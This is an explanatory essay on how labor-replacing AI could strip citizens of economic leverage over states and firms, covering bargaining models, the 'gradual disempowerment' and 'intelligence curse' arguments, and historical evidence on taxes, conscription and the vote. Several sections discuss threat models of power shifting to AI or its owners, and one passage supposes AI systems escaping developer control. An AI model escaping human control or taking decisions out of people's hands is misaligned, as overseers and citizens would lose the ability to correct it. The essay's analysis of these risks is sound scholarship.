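# Citizens' economic leverage and AI: what the disempowerment argument adds to earlier critiques of automation

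## What economic leverage is and how citizens use it

Economic leverage is the power to get concessions from others by withholding something they need. Employees use it against a firm when they strike for higher pay. Citizens use it against a government when they refuse to pay a tax or fight in a war, and a government that expects them to refuse may give way before they do. Economists and political scientists usually study this as bargaining power. The idea has recently entered the debate on artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI risk hold that states and firms treat ordinary people tolerably well largely because they need them, and that AI could end that need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out one version of this argument at length. People have worried about what machines do to workers for some two centuries. To judge whether the new argument adds anything,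 we need to know exactly what people would lose.

The size of a person's leverage is the loss they can impose by withholding something. They have leverage only if the other side needs that thing and the threat to withhold it is believable. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns these two conditions into a small game. A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, for instance by raising a tax. She can accept the loss and get 0, escape by moving her savings or working less and get E, or protest, which reduces her payoff by c. If she protests, the government either gives the thing back or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she again chooses between accepting the loss and escaping. The government gains a further L if she does not escape, because she goes on working, investing or supporting it.

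Reasoning backward from the last move gives the solution. A citizen whom the government has ignored will leave only if E is greater than 0. Otherwise the government can safely ignore her, however much it values her, because she will stay anyway. If she would leave, the government compares keeping what it took, worth 1, with giving it back and keeping her, worth L. It gives way only when L is greater than 1. Both conditions have to hold, and either can hold without the other. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, describes a senior officer whose support the ruler could not survive without, but who has nowhere to go because any successor would throw him out. An anonymous voter who prefers the challenger to a hugely popular incumbent can leave, but the incumbent does not need her support.

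Outward calm is therefore weak evidence of who has leverage. Before 1989, most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its population, which rarely protested. Then Hungary opened its border with Austria in May of that year, giving East Germans a way out for the first time since 1961, and crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin until the regime opened the Wall. Clark and colleagues conclude that the government had needed its people all along and had kept them quiet by shutting them in. The collapse fits their model well but cannot prove it, because it is a single case with many causes, including Moscow's refusal to send troops. When the model lets the government move first, a government that needs its citizens and knows they can leave does not take anything from them to begin with, so people with a great deal of leverage may rarely have to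 use it.

### What leverage is not

Economic leverage often accompanies productivity, good wages, wealth and legal rights, but is distinct from each of them. Enslaved people have produced a great deal while having very little power to stop working. If a firm can replace a skilled, productive worker tomorrow at the same cost, it loses almost nothing when that worker leaves. Wages are the result of bargaining so far, but the employer's loss if a worker walked out could be many times the wage or close to nothing. Wealth helps people hold out during a dispute, but someone who lives on savings has no work to withhold.

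The difference that matters most for politics is between leverage and a legal right, as a recent case shows. In the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion from the United Nations' main court, the judges found by ten votes to four that a 1948 labor treaty protects the right to strike, although its text never mentions strikes. The opinion is not binding, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026), and the judges left the scope of the right open. Such a right is still valuable because it protects strikers from punishment, which makes their threat to strike more credible. But it doesn't affect the other condition, the employer's need for their work, so if a warehouse runs just as well without its staff, they could strike lawfully for a year and gain nothing.

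### Four things people can withhold

The most familiar form of economic leverage is work. A strike, in the International Court of Justice's wording, is a temporary stoppage or slowdown by which groups of workers press or resist demands or voice grievances. The firm loses output and the strikers lose pay for as long as it lasts, so the outcome depends largely on who can wait longer. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the two obvious measures of this staying power, the union's strike fund and the firm's stock of finished goods. Before Margaret Thatcher's government took on the miners' union, it had Britain's Coal Board stockpile enough coal to replace the miners' output for about a year. States also depend on work, directly because they employ people such as teachers and clerks, and indirectly because so much of their revenue comes from earnings.

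Only the state depends on citizens' taxes. *Revenue Statistics 2025*, from the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, reports that taxes on personal and corporate income brought in 36.4% of the average member's tax revenue in 2023. Corporate tax accounted for 11.9 points of that, so personal income tax brought in nearly a quarter of all tax revenue. That share overstates what employees pay through income tax, because some of it falls on pensions and income from capital, but it also leaves out social security contributions, most of which are a charge on work. The dependence was growing, as the OECD found that personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024 as governments raised effective tax rates on labor.

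Citizens can withhold taxes by openly refusing to pay or by evading them. Governments cannot audit everybody, and Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, call tax payment "quasi-voluntary": a state can punish people who do not pay, but it relies on most people paying without being forced, which they are more willing to do when they think the government is legitimate. Ordinary employees have little chance to refuse, however, because in most rich countries employers deduct income tax before paying wages. The surest way for these employees to withhold income tax is to stop earning wages.

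The third thing people can withhold is their service in armies, police forces and government offices, on which the state again depends. They withhold it by disobeying, as when they refuse the draft, desert, decline to fire on a crowd or leave an order unprocessed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this restrains a government in two ways. It has to avoid antagonizing its guards or doing too much harm to the population it recruits them from, and the guards themselves can refuse particular orders. A few thousand soldiers may matter more than millions of taxpayers, especially since the ruler would need soldiers or police to break a strike or a tax revolt. Perhaps for that reason, legal protection is weakest here. The 1948 treaty lets each state decide how far its guarantees apply to the armed forces and the police.

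Finally, citizens have leverage through their spending. A boycott deprives a company of sales, so it puts pressure mainly on firms, and on states only through the taxes they collect on purchases. This leverage looks very large in aggregate, since consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy by the figure Kulveit and colleagues use. But they stress that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. A boycott by people without incomes would therefore not threaten companies.

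Votes, demonstrations and revolts can also influence a government. They are separate forms of power, and they count as economic leverage only to the extent that they stop something the government depends on economically.

### Labor share and labor-replacing AI

Three of the four, then, depend largely on paid work. Strikes depend on it directly, while taxes and boycotts depend on it because wages supply most people's taxable income and spending money. This is why the labor share comes up so often in the debate. It is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of land, buildings, machines or patents. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States for over a century. The labor share is a useful sign of how much an economy relies on people, but it doesn't directly measure their leverage, because it measures what they earn from work,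 not how much the economy would lose if they stopped working.

Labor-replacing AI means AI, with robots where needed, that can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. This is a much higher threshold than taking over particular jobs. A pocket calculator did arithmetic better than any clerk, but somebody still had to know which sums were worth doing. When a machine takes one job and employers still need people for others, the worker suffers displacement, which can be ruinous, but labor in general keeps its leverage over employers. Past the threshold, labor would lose that leverage. People would become economically unnecessary, in the sense that a firm or a state could lose their work, taxes and service and be little or no worse off. Labor-replacing AI would be like the Coal Board's pile, except that the pile would have run out after a year or so.

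### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how this could happen in a country that is getting richer. Suppose that a ruler takes in 100 a year when citizens work, pay and serve, and 20 when they refuse. Their cooperation is worth the difference, 80, which bargaining theorists call the surplus. If the two sides are equally patient and equally averse to risk, Muthoo expects them to split the surplus equally, just as a seller who would accept £50,000 for a house and a buyer who would pay £70,000 are likely to settle on £60,000. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that John Nash in 1950 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982 reached the equal split in different ways, Nash from general conditions for a solution and Rubinstein from a game of offers and counter-offers. An equal split gives the citizens 40 of the 100 and leaves the ruler with 60.

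Now the ruler acquires labor-replacing AI, and takes in 1,000 with the citizens' cooperation and 990 without it.

| | Income with cooperation | Income without it | Value of cooperation | Citizens get | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| With AI | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 5 | 995 |

The country's income has risen tenfold, but the citizens' share has fallen from 40% to 0.5%, which reduces the amount they receive from 40 to 5. They lost income because AI raised what the ruler can earn without them. If AI had raised income with their cooperation to 1,000 but left the ruler's income without it at 20, the same rule would give them 490. The ruler also has less reason to meet their demands. If they demanded 30 before AI, he would yield, because refusing would cost him 80. With AI, refusing costs him only 10, so he refuses.

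The example depends mainly on the assumption that citizens can act together. The ruler loses 80 only if everybody refuses. But each citizen would benefit from a concession whether or not she helped win it, and she bears the risks of taking part herself, so many will not join in. If only a tenth of them do, and the ruler's loss shrinks in proportion, there is 8 to bargain over and the citizens get 4. Clark and colleagues set this difficulty aside in their model, noting that overcoming it may be necessary for influence but is far from sufficient. The 40 is therefore a generous estimate of what citizens have before AI arrives, and real populations may have much less to lose.

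The equal split is a smaller worry. Poor people are usually in more of a hurry to settle, as Muthoo observes, and the side in a hurry gets less. If the citizens got only a quarter of the surplus, their income would fall from 20 to 2.5 once the ruler had AI, the same proportional drop as under an equal split. Even if they got the whole surplus, they would then receive no more than 10.

The citizens' share also depends on the kind of fallback the ruler has. The table treats his 20, or his 990, as income he keeps drawing during the dispute. If he could get it only by breaking with the citizens for good, a different rule would apply. Muthoo illustrates it with an employee on £65,001 who uses an outside offer of £65,000 to ask for a raise. The employer can ignore the request, because the employee would not leave for lower pay. By the same rule, a ruler with 20 to fall back on cannot credibly threaten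 to give up an even share of 100, so the citizens get 50. A ruler with 990 can credibly threaten to leave, so he needs to leave them only 10. These figures differ from the table's, but the citizens still get less when the ruler has a larger fallback.

In the example, the citizens have nothing to live on while they refuse. If they could instead raise 10 by farming for themselves, their bargaining position before AI would be stronger. The surplus would shrink to 70, but they would get their 10 plus half of the surplus, 45 in all. With AI, the surplus would be zero, so the ruler would have no reason to offer them anything, though they could still live off their plots.

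Two further simplifications overstate the citizens' leverage by assuming that the ruler cannot force them to work and has nobody else to satisfy. When Wiens adds an elite to the game, the ruler favors the elite if he needs its support more than the citizens' and knows that it could desert him. This holds even when the citizens meet both conditions for leverage.

The table also understates what citizens might receive, because it shows only what they can compel. A ruler may give them more out of decency or because he has an election to win. Citizens who received 500 of the 1,000 as a gift would be richer than they had ever been, but they couldn't stop him from taking it back by refusing to work. The 990 is an assumption. Whether a state or a firm with labor-replacing AI could really do without people so cheaply depends on technology and politics.

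## The argument that AI removes this leverage, premise by premise

Since late 2024, several writers have argued that states and firms really could come to do without people cheaply, and that people would then lose a good deal more than their wages. They make the case in different ways, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AI, with robots where needed, will do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
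2. The revenue, security and administration of states will then come from AI rather than from citizens.
3. States, firms and other powerful actors have served ordinary people largely because they needed them.
4. Once the need is gone, no other leverage will hold.

If all four premises are true, citizens no longer have the power to defend their interests. They could still live well if those in charge chose to be generous.

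In the worked example, cheap machine labor and a state that runs on it explain why the ruler's income without his citizens rises from 20 to 990. The claim about need means that he used to give them 40 because he had to, not out of kindness. If no other leverage works, they cannot get the 40 back by voting or rebelling.

### Where the two main versions start

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk was about machines that seize control abruptly. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, argues that a series of small improvements in AI could be enough to disempower people. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version in the proceedings of a leading machine learning conference, contrasts this concern with the abrupt scenarios.

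Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly through what the paper calls implicit alignment, which comes from the systems' reliance on people. An army or ministry staffed by people can't do much that they won't tolerate, because it stops working when they stop cooperating. Nobody has to plan this or even notice it, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. When AI takes over human roles, implicit alignment is lost first. Explicit control then weakens too, since consumers without wages have little to spend and voters face a government that can manage without them.

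The other main version began as blog posts. Rudolf Laine published *Capital, AGI, and human ambition* on December 28, 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Luke Drago soon followed with *The Intelligence Curse*, in which he set out to name the effect Laine had described and support it with evidence. By April 2025 the two had reworked their essays into a longer series, also called *The Intelligence Curse*.

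Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, begin with the incentive to invest in people. A government that taxes earnings collects more when its citizens earn more, so it pays for schools, roads and reliable courts. A company offers family leave because it competes with rivals for staff. If AI supplied the revenue instead, this spending would no longer bring a return. They call the resulting loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource wealth tends to worsen growth, government or democracy. They argue that AI, like oil, takes immense capital to exploit, that a few actors will probably control it, and that it can make those actors rich without much help from everybody else.

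### Work

Drago and Laine illustrate the premise about work with a large office-based company. In their story, by 2030 an AI lab sells a system that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee, for $10,000 a year. The company first hires fewer juniors, then lays people off in the next downturn, and each better system lets it cut one layer higher. They call this pyramid replacement. In the last stage, a few boards replace even the chief executive, though Drago and Laine admit that this is the most speculative part. Managers who would rather keep their staff cannot do so for long, because a competitor without those costs will beat them.

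Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the objection that people will find other work because they always have. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recounts that 90% of Americans lived on farms some 250 years ago. When machines took over the farm work, people could move to factories and later to offices because the machines did only a small part of what people can do. Amodei expects AI to match people's general abilities, which would make it good at the new jobs too. Developers also look for what their models still do badly and train the next model on it, so the gaps in which people might find work tend to close within months.

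Carvalho (2025) makes a similar point about displaced workers in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, a discussion paper from Oxford's economics department. When industrial machines took over manual tasks, people moved into work that needed intelligence. If AI takes over that work, there may be no higher kind of work to move into. Carvalho adds that people may also get worse at their jobs, because they will put less effort into learning skills in which they expect to compete with AI.

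These are reasons to expect a different outcome this time, but they don't settle how complete the replacement will be or when it will come. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guessed there was about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. But wages could fall that far while employers still had some use for people.

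Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but say that nobody would have an incentive to fund the schools. This answer depends on another premise, that governments fund schools for the economic return. If governments fund them because voters insist, many teachers will keep their jobs.

The premise about work is also stronger than the political argument requires. An oil state can do without its people's taxes even while they keep working for one another. Similarly, AI could end a government's dependence on its citizens' taxes well before it does nearly all work, provided that AI companies paid enough tax.

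### Revenue, security and law

Kulveit and colleagues examine the state's dependence on people in three areas: taxes, security forces and law. Their reasoning about taxes is much like Drago and Laine's. A government that relies partly on income tax loses revenue if it lets its people go uneducated or fall ill. If AI produced most of the taxable income, the government would lose much less revenue by neglecting them.

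Drago proposes using the makeup of a state's revenue to tell when this has happened. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue. When a rich country's accounts look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Drago writes, the intelligence curse has taken hold. But Drago and Laine also cite Norway as having escaped the resource curse through good government. The makeup of a state's revenue can show whether the state still needs its people's money, but not how it treats them.

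Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken the restraints that come from relying on human soldiers and police. With machines to keep order, a government could ignore unrest that would once have threatened it. Amodei similarly fears that one person or a few people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

The effect on the legal system would be harder to see. People now draft, interpret and apply the rules, and they can notice when a rule is cruel or absurd. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to hand more of this work to AI because AI will be faster and cheaper. They worry that the law could become too complex for people to understand or contest without an AI's help. Citizens might keep all the rights they have today but be unable to understand how the state reached a decision about them.

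A state that lives on taxes from AI companies still depends on those companies. Drago and Laine expect the leading labs to collect rent (income from owning a scarce resource) from every business that replaces its workers with the labs' systems, and to gain economic power that only states have had. Unless it owns the AI itself, the state exchanges dependence on millions of taxpayers for dependence on a few firms, which will find it far easier to act together than the taxpayers did.

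### Why the powerful have served people

In their chapter on the intelligence curse, Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors care about people because people bring in money and can affect those actors' hold on power, by voting or by threatening revolt. Elsewhere in the series they give three reasons why states have treated people better over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas gave individuals more moral weight, economic growth made it affordable to help the poor, and states had incentives to want free, prosperous and educated populations. AI would make help even more affordable, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict, but it would clearly remove the incentives.

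The fuller account is easier to believe, but it weakens the argument. If need was only one of three causes, the other two might be enough to protect people after it is gone. Drago and Laine reply that states compete, so a government that spends heavily on people who contribute nothing to its strength will fall behind a rival that does not. If so, rulers' motives, however decent, hardly matter in the long run.

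How much that handicap matters depends on its size. In the worked example, the ruler gives up 40% of his income before AI. Once he has AI, the same amount is only 4% of his income, so a rival who gives his people nothing gains only a small advantage. Drago and Laine reply to such arguments from abundance that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, and they observe that geopolitical tensions have risen sharply at a time of record wealth. This is good evidence that rivalry survives prosperity, but much weaker evidence that a few percent of national income would decide who wins.

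Kulveit and colleagues need only a weaker claim, which does not assume that rulers are selfish. In their account, the two things that keep institutions serving citizens are explicit control and reliance on people. A minister could sincerely want to help citizens and still run a department that serves them badly, if it no longer employs the people who would have noticed and objected.

### Votes, revolts and redistribution

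People whom nobody needs might still vote or rebel. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for any escape from the intelligence curse, but they don't expect institutions to hold out by themselves against the interests of everyone powerful. They accept that fear of revolt has led some oil-rich autocrats to build welfare states. They expect AI to make this much rarer, because a government could use it to spot nearly all serious threats early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. A ruler who had bought off his people could also return to repression later.

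They doubt that governments will redistribute much of the wealth either. The money would have to come largely from the AI companies, and a country that taxed them to pay for a universal basic income could fall behind its competitors. They also cite *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, which traces past large reductions in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never to deliberate political choice alone. Carvalho similarly argues that once elites and the rest of the population no longer depend on each other, elites have no incentive to support a basic income and have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education.

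Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes will be enough for a different reason. The economy, the state and culture influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one tends to spread to the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on changing the law, and the new law may help them automate further. People therefore cannot count on using the state to control the economy, because their influence over the state is weakening at the same time. This could well happen, but the same connections could also help people. Voters could use their leverage while they still have it to tax AI companies or limit what machines may do in government. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which effect would be stronger.

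### How much people would lose, and for how long

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild and a severe form of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people lose most of their influence over where society is going, but they may live longer and own more than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need to live, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and Kulveit and colleagues think losing control of those resources could plausibly end in extinction.

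Drago and Laine describe a similar range of outcomes. Their best case resembles a much richer Norway, but more unequal and completely static. Everybody has a high standard of living, but nobody without capital can affect the wider world. In a worse case, people who were rich when labor-replacing AI arrived become a permanent aristocracy. Drago and Laine, too, count extinction as the worst outcome.

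Both versions treat the loss as lasting. Kulveit and colleagues call it permanent, and Drago's first essay, which its author now marks as out of date, expected the outcome to be locked in between one and five years after the technology became widely available. Drago and Laine explain why recovery would be hard. People without power have usually gained it through exceptional achievements, such as founding a company or developing an influential set of ideas. If AI is better at all of these things, investors can fund a hundred AI-run startups and don't need a human founder. Unlike oil, AI can't run out, so a government has little reason to prepare to need its people again.

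Drago and Laine's claim that the hierarchy would freeze is in some tension with the rest of their case. They expect several powers to have advanced AI, and their argument about motives relies on fierce competition among them. Such competition ruins some of the competitors, so the top of the hierarchy would not stay frozen. Their reasoning supports the narrower claim that ordinary people would stay shut out whoever was winning. Even that assumes no contender would ever find it useful to seek popular support.

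### Machines or their owners

The two versions differ on who would end up with the power. In the intelligence curse, power goes to the people who own or govern AI, such as the heads of the leading labs and the rulers of the states that host them. Drago and Laine expect these powerful actors to stay under human control at least for a while. In gradual disempowerment, the owners may lose control as well. An investor who checks every decision personally will do worse than one who lets an AI decide, and a general or a minister faces the same pressure. Each handover looks sensible at the time, but after enough of them there may be no human group in charge.

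AI developers put much of their safety effort into making systems do what their designers intend. Even complete success would leave the intelligence curse in full force, because obedient machines are what let the owners do without everybody else. Kulveit and colleagues also say that such methods would be insufficient, but their reason is that institutions could drift away from human interests even if every system followed its instructions. If the developers fail and AI systems escape control, Drago and Laine's argument no longer applies, since the owners have lost their power too.

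The proposed remedies differ accordingly. Drago and Laine want to avert AI catastrophes without concentrating control, spread AI that makes individuals more productive, and strengthen democratic institutions. Spreading AI directly addresses the problem they describe, because it gives more people something of economic value. It would do less against the gradual shift of decisions to AI that worries Kulveit and colleagues, since many small owners can delegate their decisions just as a few large ones can. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

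Kulveit and colleagues also give consumers a larger role. They see buying things as one of the main ways people steer the economy, and argue that this influence weakens gradually as people's share of income shrinks. In the mild form of disempowerment, people could still decide what shops sell, but shops would make up only a small part of the economy.

Drago and Laine see consumer power as a by-product of earning. Firms might depend on customers for a short time after replacing their workers, but most consumer businesses would then fail as the customers ran out of money. This raises the old question of who would buy what the machines produced. They answer that the powerful would, because they have plenty of uses for resources. A state may want territory, for example, and a billionaire may want to colonize Mars. At the extreme, they suggest, much of the economy could run in loops without human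 consumers. This is coherent, because an economy can run on a small number of buyers. It is less clear whether the owners' wants would grow fast enough to replace the spending of whole populations.

### From blog posts to an AI company's chief executive

The idea reached academic economics almost at once. Carvalho dated the first version of the Oxford paper January 29, 2025, and had been discussing the subject with students since 2018. The paper has the same central step, that AI breaks the mutual dependence between capital and labor and with it the institutions that grew out of that dependence. But Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but terrible, whereas Drago and Laine call it the default. Carvalho also uses a different historical comparison, the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, where people lost their livelihoods and their culture together.

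Amodei is the argument's most prominent supporter. In May 2025 he told Axios that the balance of power in a democracy is premised on the average person having "leverage through creating economic value." Matthew Butterick, a lawyer, programmer and critic of the AI industry, quotes the remark at the start of a discussion of liberal democracy in *Extinction-level capitalism*.

Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on January 26, 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He distinguishes between the ways people could lose power to AI systems themselves, to governments that use force, and to a small group so rich that it controls policy. The argument about leverage concerns the third. Democracy, he writes, is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and without that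 need its implicit social contract may stop working. He worries that this is already starting to happen.

Amodei's figures are about wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, or some $600 billion at today's scale, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. AI could produce personal fortunes well into the trillions. These figures bear on how much influence a few people could buy, which is a slightly different question from whether anyone needs the rest of the population. The very rich can dominate a government even while their companies employ millions. Amodei offers no new evidence on the link between democracy and the need for ordinary people, and says that others have already written about it. His endorsement matters mainly because his company is building the technology.

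Amodei's remedies also show how hard it is to replace lost leverage. He favors progressive taxation and more philanthropy, and suggests that companies may be able to keep paying employees long after they stop being useful. Each would give people money but no way to insist on it. He describes his economic proposals as ways to buy time. In a later essay on policy, he put tax policy and the balance of power between state and society among five areas that need rethinking because of AI.

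### Six elements for comparing earlier authors

Many earlier writers on machines hold part of this argument, so a comparison needs smaller pieces than the four premises. Six will do:

1. **People are unnecessary to firms.** Employers in general could lose human labor at little or no cost. Displacement from a particular job is not enough. Nor is a reserve army, Marx's name for the unemployed, because they remain useful to employers by holding wages down.
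2. **People are unnecessary to states.** The government could also do without their taxes, their military service and their work in its offices.
3. **Political standing depends on being needed.** People keep their rights, votes or public services largely because somebody powerful needs something from them. A prediction that people without work will be poor or bored does not count.
4. **Ordinary incentives suffice, without a plot.** Firms cut costs and states compete, and the result follows even if nobody intends it. A story about a coup or a rebellion of machines lacks this element.
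5. **The loss is permanent.** Neither new kinds of work nor a later revolt restores people's position.
6. **Rentier states show the pattern.** The author points to states that live mainly on rents, usually from oil sold abroad, as evidence of how rulers behave when they don't need their people's taxes.

The comparison with rentier states is evidence for the argument, but an author can reach the same conclusion without it, as Carvalho's introduction does. The link between political standing and being needed is harder to leave out. Without it, an author may fully explain unemployment but still needs another reason to expect the unemployed to lose their say in government.

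## Did citizens win rights because rulers needed them?

The claim that powerful people have served ordinary people largely because they needed them is about the past, so existing evidence can test it more directly than the other three premises. Historians and political scientists studied the question for decades without thinking about AI. Many of their theories describe a bargain in which rulers wanted something, people could refuse it, and rights were the price, but the theories disagree about what rulers wanted. The premise gets real support if they wanted taxes or soldiers, but much less if they mainly wanted to avoid a revolution, because people don't have to be useful to revolt.

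### Taxes in exchange for a say

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, modeled the tax bargain with the rise of western Europe's parliaments in mind. If a government simply demands more revenue, people who can hide or move their property will do so, and the government may collect little. It can do better by giving them some of the policies they want, so that they pay more willingly. People with more mobile property get better terms, so a merchant who could ship his silver to another port was in a stronger position than a peasant who could not move his field.

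This model combines need and a believable threat, the two conditions for leverage. It also implies that the ruler will bargain mostly with people who own a lot and can move it. A landless laborer gains nothing from that bargaining unless his interests coincide with a merchant's.

Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that English monarchs had to concede more than French ones because they had less bargaining power relative to their subjects. Tilly (1985) gave ordinary people a larger role, arguing that their resistance forced would-be rulers to offer protection and accept limits on what they could do.

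Tilly's later essay, *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, sets out the sequence. After about 1750, European armies and navies grew so large that rulers hired fewer mercenaries, recruited more of their own subjects and raised new taxes to pay them. People resisted these demands in ways ranging from foot-dragging to rebellion, and rulers responded with force, persuasion and bargaining. In the process, rulers built administrations that dealt with ordinary people directly rather than through nobles and guilds. These struggles produced citizenship, with enforceable rights and duties on both sides, though no one had designed it. Tilly therefore lists extensive domestic taxation among the conditions for broad citizenship and binding consultation of citizens, and contrasts it with revenue that states such as oil producers draw directly from exports.

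*No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis, 2015) argues that England, the standard example of the tax bargain, doesn't fit it. In the thirteenth century, representation was a duty imposed by an already strong crown. The king ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind their communities to decisions made at the center. The communities bore the cost, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Because the crown could also tax the great nobles, they had a reason to organize and limit its power. In France, where local groups were independent enough to bargain hard over taxes, no national system of representation took hold. When Britain demanded taxes from its American colonists and they demanded representation, the two sides reached no bargain and the colonists revolted.

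This is a serious problem for the story in which a weak king sells rights for cash, but less so for the premise, because the English crown depended on its subjects' money even if it took the money first and faced their demands afterward. Boucoyannis also allows that bargaining may have been decisive later, when existing parliaments admitted wider groups, which included most people's ancestors.

### Mass armies

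Armies involved the poor more directly than taxes on merchants did. In 1792, revolutionary France gave the vote to wage earners without property, largely, as Tilly recounts, on the argument that men who risked their lives for a government should help elect it. Many of them resisted serving. A call for troops in March 1793 set off an uprising in the Vendée, in western France, and over the following years almost every department in the south listed at least 30% of its conscripts as missing. But Napoleon soon conscripted men on a vast scale while allowing them no real say in government, which shows that a state can badly need soldiers and still get them by force.

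Tax rates offer some evidence on whether mass armies made governments serve ordinary people better. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) uses the top rate of income tax in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013, with about 600 observations at five-year intervals. It compares each country with itself over time, allowing for trends that all the countries shared. After a country mobilized for mass warfare, its top rate was about 17 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 6.5. A second method, which controls for the previous top rate, put the increase at 15 points. Universal male suffrage had no such effect. The first method gave an increase of 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, and the second gave a decrease of about 2 points.

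In Britain, the total tax burden on an income of £10,000 rose from 8% to 42.5% between 1913 and 1918, while the burden on £100 rose from 5.4% to 9.9%. Inheritance taxes followed the same pattern. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared changes in countries that mobilized or extended the vote with changes in countries that did not. They again found very strong evidence that mobilization raised taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did.

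These results are about taxes on the rich and don't directly show how people got the vote. They do suggest that governments treated the poor better when they needed them to fight. Scheve and Stasavage think conscription made it hard to resist the argument that, in fairness, a state requiring poor men to risk their lives should also tax the rich more, so they don't see the taxes simply as a way to secure obedience. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, trade unions and the left called for the "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced the tax.

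The argument could work only where rulers had to listen to it. By the first method, mobilization raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point in countries without them. By the second method, the difference is smaller and could be due to chance. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised the tax burden on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Being needed seems to have helped ordinary people mostly when they already had some political power.

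Rich democracies have since lost much of their need for mass armies. Railroads had made such armies possible, and Scheve and Stasavage point out that precision weapons have made them less desirable. According to EuropeNow's review of their later book, *Taxing the Rich*, supporters of progressive taxes went on the defensive as memories of the world wars faded. Tax rates on the rich fell, but Britain and the United States ended conscription without taking away anybody's vote. This is some of the best available evidence on what happens when governments need their citizens less, though it covers only part of that need, because these governments still depended on the same people's work and taxes.

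### The threat of revolt

In the best-known formal theory of how the poor got the vote, a rich elite shares power because it fears unrest. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite couldn't just hand out money instead, because nobody would believe the payments would continue.

In an invented example of the model, four people in five are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the rest are rich and earn 300. The rich govern. They can tax incomes at up to 40% and divide the proceeds equally among everyone, but above that rate people would move all their production into the household, where the state cannot tax it. At the maximum rate, a poor person ends up with 70 and a rich one with 220. The poor are able to revolt only occasionally, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. A revolt would destroy about half of the country's wealth. The poor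 would seize the rest, which would give them 61 a year each from then on and leave the rich with nothing.

In a dangerous year, the rich can offer the maximum transfer. Once the danger passes, they have no reason to continue it, and the poor know this. If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the offer is worth as much to a poor person as a steady income of 70 − 18*s*, where *s* is the share of safe years. The table compares this with the alternatives.

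| What a poor person can expect | Equivalent steady income |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 |
| Transfers only in dangerous years, one year in five | 55.6 |
| Revolt | 61 |
| Transfers only in dangerous years, four years in five | 66.4 |
| The vote | 70 |

If dangerous years are rare, transfers are worth less than a revolt, so the poor will reject them. If they have the vote, the poor can set the tax every year, including the safe ones, because they are a majority. They prefer that to a revolt, and the rich would rather keep 220 than nothing, so the rich extend the vote. But if the danger returns in four years out of five, the poor can rely on transfers most of the time, so the rich can prevent a revolt without giving up power. In this example, the threshold is one year in two.

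This implies, oddly, that a well-organized working class may be less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Their British evidence about rulers' motives is strong. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." The reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, followed a sharp downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Ordinary people also got more from the state afterward, with the share of ten-year-olds in school rising from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

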